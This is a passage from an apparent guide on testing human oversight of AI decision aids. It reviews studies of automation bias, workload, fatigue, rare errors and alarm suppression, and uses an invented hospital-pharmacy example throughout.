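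A much larger experiment with teachers partly answers the objection. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to regrade one student exercise each. The exercise already had a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from a colleague or from an algorithmic grading system. A list beside it showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. Half of the teachers got an exercise with four correct answers, where the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, and the rest got one with a single correct answer, where the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

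The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from the algorithm, a gap of 0.20 points, or 14 per cent. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widened the gap to 0.30 points, which is 22 per cent of 1.38 and the paper's headline figure.

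When the grade of 5 was too lenient, teachers were off by 1.93 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 if it was labelled as an algorithm's. The adjusted difference was not significant, but its 95 per cent interval ran from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh grades can't be ruled out. The result therefore doesn't establish that teachers defer to AI only when it is strict. Testers should still plant errors in both directions, because a dosing test with only overdoses could miss a bias that appears with underdoses.

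So the AI label can matter even when the advice is identical. But most of the remaining error also occurred with the colleague's label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still ended up 1.38 points away from an answer they had practically been given. The experiment isolates the effect of the label well, but it can't measure how much of the error came from seeing the suggested 5, because no group graded the exercise without a suggested grade.

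It is also unclear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent, yet they report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient grades. The teachers answered the questions about ability after grading, so they may have answered partly to justify what they had just done.

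*What is Human in Judgment?* also varied the label. Its 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public, matched for age and university education, had seven to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Cadets changed it 6.5 per cent of the time with the AI and 6.1 per cent with the analyst, and the public 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was significant. The adviser's record did influence the cadets, as that sort of information should. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the source had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way.

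The paper's main finding is that cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. They followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups.

However, the cadets were already better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after adjusting for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways. For example, the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI and people's experience of it had changed considerably. The comparison suggests that military education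 may help, but an experiment that randomly assigned the education would be needed to show it.

AI advice can also be compared with advice from a familiar tool instead of a human adviser. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal about urinary tract infections. They labelled it either as an AI prediction or as the result of a dipstick test, which such physicians commonly use, and kept its accuracy the same. In the pharmacy, the equivalent would be to compare the AI's dose with one from the printed dosing table that the pharmacist has relied on for years. The table is often a more natural comparison than a colleague, since it is what the AI replaced.

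### What counts as automation bias

Researchers disagree about which comparison, if any, a claim of automation bias requires. The loosest rule requires none. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, records automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. This rule also counts trainees who would have made the same mistake alone. Under it, the pharmacists in the invented example have an automation bias of 55 per cent, although they would have chosen the overdose in 20 per cent of orders anyway.

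At the other extreme, the objection of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu implies that only the last 10 points in the invented example have anything to do with automation. That position is reasonable for a psychologist studying whether people treat machines differently from other advisers, but it is less suitable for a safety test. The patient still gets the overdose if a pharmacist gives the AI's output more weight than the evidence warrants, even if she trusts her colleagues too much as well.

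The label comparison also leaves out some of the differences between an AI and a colleague. To keep everything else equal, the experimenter has to present the same advice under both labels, in the same form and equally often. In a real pharmacy, the AI proposes a dose for every order all evening, while a colleague might comment on three. If constant advice gradually makes operators check less, an experiment that changes only the label will not detect that effect.

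If the budget allows only one control condition, the unaided baseline is the best choice for most tests. The colleague's label becomes useful when the hospital is choosing a remedy. If pharmacists approve wrong doses labelled as a colleague's as often as those labelled as the AI's, a campaign about the dangers of AI will probably achieve little, and the hospital should look at how pharmacists check proposals in general.

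Both of the usual ways to get an unaided baseline have a drawback. Operators who handle the same cases with and without advice in separate sessions may do better the second time, so half of them should start with the advice. Asking for a judgment just before showing the advice, as in the West Point experiment, takes only one session, but it forces operators to think about each case before they see the AI's answer, which they may never do at work. Some designers recommend this step as a safeguard and call it "cognitive forcing".

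### When the AI gets worse

An AI that has worked well for months can start to fail, perhaps because of a software fault or a change in the patients. The operator then has to catch individual errors and also notice that the system is no longer as reliable as it was.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated such a failure and also tested cognitive forcing. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI also classified each recording, and participants had read that it was 96 per cent accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set its answers so that it was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings,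 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The others gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

Participants classified 81.5 per cent of recordings correctly in the first block and 58.3 per cent in the last. The initial answers of those who judged first did not get significantly worse, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall. Participants with the AI did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it.

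In the last block, the AI was always wrong and only two answers were possible, so every mistake matched the AI's answer. Participants agreed with the AI in 41.7 per cent of readings. Some of these mistakes would have happened without the advice, so this figure is an upper limit on the share of readings in which the advice caused a mistake.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 people, whose scores varied widely, so the difference of 12.5 points has a standard error of about 7 and could easily be due to chance. It is not enough to conclude that judging first does harm. The paper does report a statistically significant difference in how the two groups' scores changed over the four blocks.

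A loss of confidence may explain this result. Among participants who judged first, confidence in their initial answers declined over the session, even though those answers stayed about as accurate. Their confidence began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported accuracy of 96 per cent led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. If so, making operators commit to a judgment is of limited use, because they will abandon it as soon as it conflicts with the output of a system reported to be highly accurate.

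Few participants noticed that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned this without prompting, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. In the last block, the researchers had paired the sound of each heartbeat with the picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

The higher figure may be too high, since a direct question invites people to say they noticed something. A control group whose AI stayed at 90 per cent throughout would have shown how many people report a decline that never occurred. It would also have helped to separate the effect of falling reliability from that of block position, because the blocks always came in the same order. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so there is no way to tell how much of the final drop in performance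 they caused.

The experiment gives test designers a reason to score detection of a failing system separately from detection of single errors. Participants rejected more than half of the wrong answers in the last block, yet most did not report that the AI had become unreliable. An operator who behaves this way would keep correcting individual doses without telling anyone that the system should be switched off.

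### When rejecting the AI takes more effort

In many jobs, accepting the AI's output takes one click, while rejecting it means filling in a form or making a phone call. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether that extra effort matters. They had 2,784 people in the United States check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. For each of ten tables, participants could accept the figure or flag it as wrong.

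The experiment varied three things independently, which made eight conditions. Some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to enter the correct figure. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. A week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey, participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The delay was meant to stop the survey from influencing how they did the task.

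Participants who had to type the correct figure made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in criterion, because the typing requirement did not change the evidence in the tables but gave people a reason to want more of it before flagging a suggestion. Calculating d' and the criterion separately for the two groups would show whether the participants who had to type also checked less carefully.

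A test must therefore make rejection as laborious as it is at work. If a pharmacist normally has to telephone a doctor before changing a dose, a test in which she only has to press "reject" will make her look more vigilant than she is. A hospital that finds too many wrong doses getting through could try making them easier to reject before it pays for more training.

Attitudes predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they weren't simply flagging everything. Scepticism can't be randomly assigned, so this is a correlation, and teaching enthusiasts about AI's faults may not make them good checkers. But the correlation does mean that volunteers for a test may be unrepresentative. A hospital that tests its oversight on the staff keenest on the new system may get worse results than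 it would from the rest of its staff, or better results if the sceptics volunteer.

In the *Harvard Data Science Review* version of *Bias in the Loop*, neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The accuracy result is slightly surprising because earlier research cited by Beck and colleagues found that people rely more on a system when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Perhaps three tables are too few to make an impression. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to establish their AI's credibility, but their experiment can't show whether this made a difference because it had no group that skipped those ten.

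### What carries over to professionals

The people checking emissions figures were online workers with no stake in whether the figures were right, whereas a pharmacist can lose their licence over a mistake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of research on AI that explains its recommendations, found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers, for instance to predict whether a criminal would reoffend, or gave experts a task outside their normal work. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs, and all four studies that found none had used experts on familiar tasks.

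Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in other ways. Most of those that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is already in the data. Expertise and a familiar task do not guarantee that people will catch the AI's errors. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had both, yet even the most experienced did far worse when the AI was wrong. They may have taken less care than usual because the readings had no consequences for any patient.

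Professionals can also give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve the performance of professional radiologists on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped.

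The same behaviour could produce both this result and that of the mammography experiment, although the two seem to contradict each other. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with the AI in a hundred cases and accepts its suggestion in half of them, roughly at random. If the AI is right in 90 of the hundred, she accepts five wrong suggestions and rejects 45 right ones. Researchers who look only at the AI's errors will conclude that she trusts it too much, because she accepted half of them, while researchers who look at all hundred cases will conclude that she trusts it too little. Her problem is that she can't tell when the AI is wrong, and trusting it more or less wouldn't fix that.

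Experts in laboratories also encounter far more AI errors than they would at work. The AI was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the test set, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. It was wrong for half of the heart sounds, and for half of the cases given to the misled group of physicians in Pakistan. Experimenters have little choice, because with an AI that is wrong once in a hundred cases, each radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to encounter 12 errors.

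Frequent errors in laboratory experiments may well put people on their guard, in which case the experiments underestimate how often operators follow any given error at work. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that gives this some support. The review found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

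Total harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the invented pharmacy example, every hundred wrong proposals add 35 overdoses compared with no proposals, and every hundred right ones prevent 15. If 30 per cent of proposals are wrong, as in the mammography test set, the AI causes 10.5 overdoses per hundred orders and prevents 10.5, so it has no net benefit. If 1 per cent are wrong, it causes 0.35 and prevents nearly 15. Even if the pharmacists became so complacent that they accepted every wrong proposal, the AI would cause only 0.8.

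A hospital therefore can't judge its AI from the bias score alone. It also needs to know how often the system errs on the hospital's own patients and what kinds of errors it makes. The calculation weights all overdoses equally, so it would understate the harm from an AI that prevented overdoses of cough syrup but caused overdoses of blood thinners.

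## Setting realistic workload and stress

Volunteers in a laboratory usually have one task, enough time and frequent errors to find. The pharmacist had twenty orders waiting and alarms every few minutes, and she did not know whether a serious error would come up that evening. She could score far better in a quiet room than on that shift, so a test has to reproduce the conditions of the job.

### Recording the job

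The tester first needs to know how many cases operators handle per hour, how many tasks they have open at once, how often people interrupt them, how long they work, how much time they have for each decision and how often the AI is wrong. Most of this is in the logs or easy to observe. The AI's error rate is harder to measure, because the logs contain only the errors that somebody caught. A hospital can ask specialists to recheck a random sample of approved orders, but if one order in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 3,000 will contain only about three errors, so the estimate will be rough.

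Testing at an average workload can be misleading. In *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) draw on first-hand experience of air traffic control at their country's busiest airport to describe orderly stretches that give way to sudden peaks. A pharmacy that averages 40 orders an hour might likewise get 20 in one hour and 90 in another, and a test at a steady 40 would leave out the hour when errors are most likely to get through. It is better to replay the log of a real busy evening, with every order arriving at its original time.

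People who supervise AI agents have a different kind of queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents that have both stopped work to wait for an answer from the same person. A realistic test would include that queue, but would not necessarily require people to watch the agents live. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 software developers, found that they gave agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring optional and later review easier. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, so other workplaces may differ.

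### More tasks and less time

Once the test runs at the recorded values, the tester can change one of them at a time. For example, the pharmacy could raise the pace from 40 orders an hour to 60 while keeping the errors, the AI's advice and the length of the session the same. If the session also got longer, the tester couldn't tell which change had caused any extra misses.

The effect of time pressure is hard to predict. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. This may be partly because checking the AI takes extra time in some jobs, while reading its advice takes extra time in others. A tester therefore can't assume that a tight deadline will make operators rely more on the AI, and should set the same time limit as the real job.

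Researchers know more about how operators perceive their own workload. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students run a simulated air traffic sector, where they accepted aircraft, handed them on, and prevented conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other). Automation helped with 24 of the 30 conflicts and failed on the other six, which the students had to notice for themselves. For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts on its own, while for the rest it only highlighted aircraft that might conflict. The simulation paused every three minutes so that the students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10.

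In a logistic model, a student's odds of resolving a conflict that the automation had missed fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point their workload rose above their own average. A student who normally resolves 80 per cent of such conflicts would resolve about 70 per cent after a one-point rise and about 57 per cent after a two-point rise.

This effect appeared within individuals, but in the data as a whole, students who reported a higher average workload than others did not resolve significantly fewer conflicts. Both results can be true because one person may rate a workload 7 that another would rate 4, and some people cope well with a load that they rate as heavy. At work, managers may also give the busiest shifts to the most capable staff. A hospital that compared its busy pharmacists with its quiet ones could therefore find no difference even if every one of them did worse when busy. It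 should test each pharmacist at several levels of workload and compare her results across those levels.

The study does not prove that workload caused the misses. Students rated their workload a few minutes before each failure, so the ratings weren't a reaction to missing it, but the researchers measured workload rather than setting it. A difficult stretch of traffic could have both raised the ratings and made the next conflict harder to spot. An earlier study by the same group, with 102 students and automation that resolved conflicts on its own, found no effect of workload. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been easier to detect in the newer study because its students reported heavier workloads. With six failures per student, the results also provide little evidence of how much workload impairs any one student's performance.

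### Long sessions and lost sleep

European rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. The limit probably comes from laboratory experiments in which people watch for a simple, rare signal and often get worse at spotting it after 15 to 20 minutes. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) examined whether the limit makes sense for baggage screening. In a laboratory, 71 professional screeners worked through an hour of images, either without stopping or with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, although those without breaks reported more distress.

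A four-month field study followed at a European airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time. Software inserted fictional threats into the images, and the screeners' hit rate on these fell over a session only when they were handling many images per minute. They also sent fewer bags for a manual search and decided faster. Buser interprets this as a change in criterion, meaning that screeners wanted more evidence before stopping a bag, rather than a loss of ability. But the screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and did so after 35 minutes on average. The longest sessions therefore came disproportionately from people who felt able to continue, so the study may understate the decline among staff who cannot choose when to stop.

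The airport result also shows why changing one condition at a time isn't enough. A tester who lengthened sessions only at an ordinary pace would have found no decline. After testing each condition separately, it is worth testing the worst combination that actually occurs, such as the last hour of a late shift with a full queue.

Losing sleep is different from working a long session. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 trained military personnel awake for about 24 hours. The participants searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats at 07:00, 18:00, 00:30 and 07:00 the next morning. An automatic system circled possible targets in every session except one, which was either the first or the second for each person.

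With the system's help, participants found 79 per cent of the main targets when rested, 81 per cent after midnight and 78 per cent the next morning, but they became worse at judging their own answers. On a five-point scale, their confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5, while their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same. Their trust in the system fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, although the system behaved the same way throughout. In this job, confidence ratings influence what the navy sends to investigate, so a test that recorded only hits would have missed this decline in judgment. A tired pharmacist might similarly catch as many errors as usual but be more confident when she is wrong, and so less likely to ask anyone.

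Nobody worked without the automatic system when tired, so the study can't show whether it protected people from fatigue. Smith and colleagues had found in an earlier study that performance also held up without it. They think expertise and practice are more likely explanations, since the tired sessions always came last. A modest decline could also have gone undetected, because each session had only five main targets and one miss lowered a person's score by 20 percentage points. Fatigue affected the air traffic students more. They were 1.40 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point that their fatigue rose above their own average.

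### Checking the load

Giving operators more work does not guarantee that they feel busier, because they may check less. A tester therefore needs to measure perceived workload separately. This measure is most useful when operators also complete it after ordinary shifts, because the aim is for the test to feel like the job, not just for one half of the test to feel harder than the other.

The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Operators rate the mental, physical and time demands of the work, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. They usually fill it in afterwards, so one set of ratings has to cover both the lulls and the peaks. Asking a single question during the task can track changes in workload, and in the air traffic study such ratings agreed reasonably well with the longer questionnaire. But pausing to ask also gives operators a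 rest. Over longer periods they stop answering. Grzeszczuk and colleagues cite a two-week stay in a simulated lunar base during which even researchers had trouble completing short reports regularly.

Software can't yet fill in the questionnaire for the operators. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) had AI agents stand in for participants and give the ratings. The agents recognised most of the changes the researchers made to increase workload, but missed some in email and website tasks. Simulated ratings might help a tester choose which conditions to try, but the operators still have to confirm the result.

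Another approach is to add a simple secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. Slower responses probably mean that the main job is taking up more attention. However, the extra task adds to the load, and some operators will attend to the tone at the expense of the orders. Timing something they already do, such as answering the telephone, is less artificial. The task also has to be hard enough that performance drops as workload rises. In the air traffic study, nearly everyone accepted and handed on aircraft correctly, so accuracy on those duties could not have been used to measure workload.

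Eye tracking can show whether an operator looked at the kidney results, but not whether she took them in. Visual search researchers call such failures "look but fail to see" errors. Heart rate and skin conductance are even harder to interpret, since coffee or a flight of stairs also raises heart rate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, found that physiological measures varied widely from person to person and barely distinguished good from poor oversight within the same person. Time was a better indicator, as people who detected a defect tended to have spent longer on the task and paused more. Asking participants how they felt would not have helped much, because many were highly confident after missing a defect.

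Sensors are more dependable for checking whether a person has slept. In the undersea study, a wristband estimated alertness from movement and hours awake. The average score fell from above 80 out of 100 in the daytime to 58 by the last morning, below the threshold of 70 for a high risk of mistakes. The researchers excluded five of the original 41 participants because they couldn't confirm that those five had stayed awake.

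### When errors are rare

Prevalence, the share of cases that contain an error, may distort the result more than any other difference between a test and a job. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. It occurs in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and has proved hard to remove.

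*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity (d') did not change reliably. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

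An invented example shows how much a high error rate in a test can overstate an operator's performance at work. Suppose a pharmacist has a d' of 2. In a test where 30 per cent of orders are wrong, her criterion is neutral, and she catches 84 per cent of the errors while wrongly stopping 16 per cent of the sound orders. She couldn't keep that criterion on the ward, because with 320 orders in a shift and one error per thousand, she would stop about 51 sound orders a shift and catch an error only about once every four shifts. If her criterion at work rises to 1, she stops about 2 per cent of sound orders and catches 50 per cent of errors. Her ability is the same, but she misses three times as many errors as the test suggested. Some of the increase in her criterion is sensible, since rarer errors justify a stricter one.

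Mind wandering may be a bigger cause of misses than the criterion. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for much of the difference in accuracy in most of their analyses, though they believe rarity also has some direct effect. The causal claim is tentative because they measured mind wandering but did not control it. The cause matters for the remedy, because reminding operators that errors exist may correct a criterion but won't help for long if their attention drifts.

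The obvious solution is to test at the real error rate. The table shows how long that takes for one pharmacist who handles 40 orders an hour in eight-hour shifts.

| Share of orders with an error | Orders needed for 20 errors | Orders needed for 100 errors | Shifts needed for 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67 | 333 | 1 |
| 10% | 200 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 100,000 | 313 |

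At one error per thousand orders, the test would take well over a year of full-time work, and nearly three quarters of the shifts would contain no error. Stopping at 20 errors would still take 63 shifts and give only a rough estimate of the hit rate.

One compromise is to give up individual scores and pool people. Fifty pharmacists working six shifts each would meet about 96 errors between them.

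Testers can also use an error rate between those of the laboratory and the job, such as 2 per cent, and treat the result as an upper limit on what operators would catch at work. Testing at several rates shows how quickly performance falls as errors become rarer. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between prevalence and criterion, but most of their data came from rates of 2 to 5 per cent and few from below 1 per cent, so extending the line to one in a thousand is a guess. Airports raise the rate on the job by projecting fictional threats onto a small share of real bags.

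A third compromise is to measure sensitivity in a short test with many errors and the criterion in ordinary work. If the pharmacist has a d' of 2 in the test and wrongly queries 2.3 per cent of sound orders on the ward, the bell-curve model predicts that she catches 50 per cent of errors there. If the evidence varies more among faulty orders than among sound ones, as it seems to in baggage screening, the same data imply about 66 per cent (with a ratio of 0.6 between the two standard deviations). Both estimates are too high if her mind wanders more at work than in the test.

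Operators need time to get used to whichever rate the tester chooses. In the laboratory study of baggage screeners, the screeners' criterion kept shifting during the first 20 minutes, even though they knew in advance how common threats would be. A ten-minute test would have missed much of the effect.

The spacing of errors also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some of the AI agents' defects were silent, meaning that nothing drew attention to them. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a test with closely spaced errors measures people when they are unusually alert.

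Feedback should match the job too. The pharmacist seldom learns that she has missed something, but many experiments tell people after every case whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback increases the shift in criterion, probably because it keeps confirming how rare targets are. Without feedback, people sorting ambiguous cases into categories sometimes shift the other way and see the rare category more often, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*.

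Finally, the test should show whatever the AI displays when it finds nothing wrong. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), students searched mammograms with an aid that was right two thirds of the time. A tenth of the mammograms contained a cancer. The students missed more cancers overall when the aid showed a message on every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", than when it showed one only for suspected cancers. If the pharmacy's AI puts a green tick beside every dose it considers safe, a test without the ticks will probably make the pharmacists look more careful than they are.

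### Stress, consequences and consent

A tester can reproduce the queue, the deadline and the tiredness, but not the danger to a patient. Testers can, however, make people take the task more seriously. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) had volunteers without medical training search mammograms, 4 per cent of which contained a cancer. Volunteers missed fewer cancers when the researchers stressed the medical importance of the task beforehand. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters but not those searching for cancers, perhaps because looking for cancer already felt important.

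Real consequences might therefore make operators more careful than they are in a test, but a real emergency could also have the opposite effect. Grzeszczuk and colleagues cite the Yerkes–Dodson law, according to which people perform best at moderate arousal and worse when bored or overwhelmed. The most realistic simulators, with smoke in the cockpit or live voices on the radio, come closer to an emergency, but everyone in them knows that nobody will die. A test can show that an operator fails under a heavy but safe load, but a pass is weaker evidence about how she would act in a crisis.

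Testers can increase the pressure by deceiving operators, but this has drawbacks. In another of their experiments, Kunar and colleagues falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40 per cent of cancers when most people missed 20 per cent. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity did not change significantly. Misleading working pharmacists in this way could damage their confidence and make them doubt accurate feedback later. A tester who misleads operators should tell them the truth before they go back to work.

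Fatigue and overload put both the operator and others at risk, so a hospital should not create them on purpose while real patients depend on the result. Buser studied long sessions in the laboratory first because a decline in performance at a checkpoint could have let real threats through, and moved to the airport only after finding no decline. In the undersea study, participants needed an officer's approval to volunteer and could withdraw at any time without penalty, and the researchers made sure that an alert person drove them home. In a hospital, the person asking for volunteers may also write the rota. Staff can refuse more easily if someone outside the department recruits them and keeps the list of who declined.

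## Measuring alarm suppression and alarm response

Alarms add to an operator's workload, and operators who are short of time often hide or ignore them to save time. The pharmacist hid her lower-priority interaction alarms at seven and dismissed a serious one at nine. To measure how much protection such alarms still give, a tester has to know what can happen to an alarm between the software that raises it and the person who should act on it.

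The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (YA-711, 2001) separates several things that people loosely call suppression. It uses that word only when the system hides an alarm by rule. The table lists this as "automatic suppression" because alarm suppression, more broadly, also includes filtering and shelving. The guideline defines the first four terms in the table but not silencing or neglect.

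| Term | What happens | What the operator can still see | Example in the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The system removes the alarm before it reaches any display | Nothing | The program discards all interaction alarms for skin creams |
| Automatic suppression | The system keeps the alarm off the main display under set conditions | An entry in a more detailed display | Alarms for repeat prescriptions appear only in the patient's record |
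| Shelving | The operator takes the alarm off the main list for a time | An entry on a separate list | The pharmacist hides one recurring alarm until ten o'clock |
| Inhibiting | Someone disconnects the alarm from the automatic action it would trigger | The alarm | A warning appears, but the program no longer holds the order |
| Silencing | The operator turns off the sound | The alarm, on the screen | The pharmacist mutes the computer |
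| Neglect | The operator sees or acknowledges the alarm but does not investigate or act | The alarm | The pharmacist dismisses the warfarin alarm unread |

The pharmacist's action at seven doesn't quite match any row. Shelving is meant as a temporary last resort against nuisance alarms, but she hid a whole class of alarms with no end time. If the program keeps them on a list she can open, she has in effect shelved them indefinitely. If it discards them, she has filtered them, and the logs won't include the ones she missed. A tester should find out which the program does before relying on the logs.

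Operators can easily miss that an alarm has been inhibited because it looks the same as before. On an oil platform, an inhibited alarm still sounds when pressure is too high, but the plant no longer shuts down automatically. The operator may be the last barrier without knowing it. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate therefore wants control rooms to keep a list of every inhibited alarm, with the time, reason, expected duration and person responsible.

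### When hiding an alarm is sound

During an emergency shutdown, pumps stop and pressures fall, and each event can set off an alarm. The operator expects these alarms but needs to notice unexpected problems, such as a valve that failed to close. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends hiding the expected alarms from the main display. It recommends the same for duplicates, alarms from equipment under test or out of service, and alarms that simply follow from another alarm, unless they are important in their own right.

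Hidden alarms must stay available on a detailed display, and operators need to know the rules for hiding them. The system must not hide an alarm based on an unreliable signal. In the pharmacy, it would be sound to show one alarm instead of six when six orders for the same patient raise the same interaction. Hiding an alarm because the patient has taken both medicines for a year would be risky unless the program also checks whether the kidney results have changed.

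A simulator study from 2000 suggests that operators can do without a large share of their alarms. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators each completed 16 trials in a full simulator at Halden, Norway. The researchers varied how the alarms looked, how many the system removed, and whether it put the less important ones on a separate screen or hid them until the operator asked for them. Removing nuisance alarms cut the total by about half, and also removing redundant ones cut it by about three quarters.

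The operators preferred the largest reduction. They also preferred to have the removed alarms hidden but available on request, rather than shown in a second list that might distract them. They found no important information among the alarms the system had removed. But the changes had little effect on how well they ran the plant. The researchers' explanation is that all the alarm designs were good and that crews could get the same information elsewhere. Every crew also handled every disturbance effectively, which left little room for improvement, and six crews are too few to reveal a modest effect.

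Since the system never hid anything that mattered, the study can't show what crews would do if it did. To find out, a tester has to plant a fault whose alarm the rules wrongly hide. Engineers can do much of this work without operators by replaying old logs that contain known faults and counting how many of the alarms the rules would have hidden.

Suppressing an alarm removes a safeguard if the safety calculation relies on someone responding to it. According to *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, engineers usually assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, engineers may be able to claim one in a hundred, but no better. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once a year and the operator's response is the only protection.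 At one failure in ten, an accident happens about once a decade. Hiding the alarm raises that to about once a year if nothing else draws attention to the fault.

A tester can check such an assumption. A team that fails one time in ten would handle 29 independent alarms without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time, so a clean run of 29 is reasonable evidence that the team does better than that. Equally strong evidence that a team fails less than one time in a hundred would require a clean run of 299. Few exercises are that long, so a hospital should be wary of anyone who relies on a failure rate that low.

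### Why operators stop responding

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose that one order in 200 is faulty, and that a program raises an alarm for 95 per cent of faulty orders and 5 per cent of sound ones. In 20,000 orders, it raises 95 real alarms and 995 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. In general:

share of alarms that are real = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

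Here p is the prevalence of faults, H is the program's hit rate and F is its false-alarm rate. Even if the program caught every fault, the result would still be about 9 per cent. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect, as the table shows.

| Program | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Faults without an alarm |
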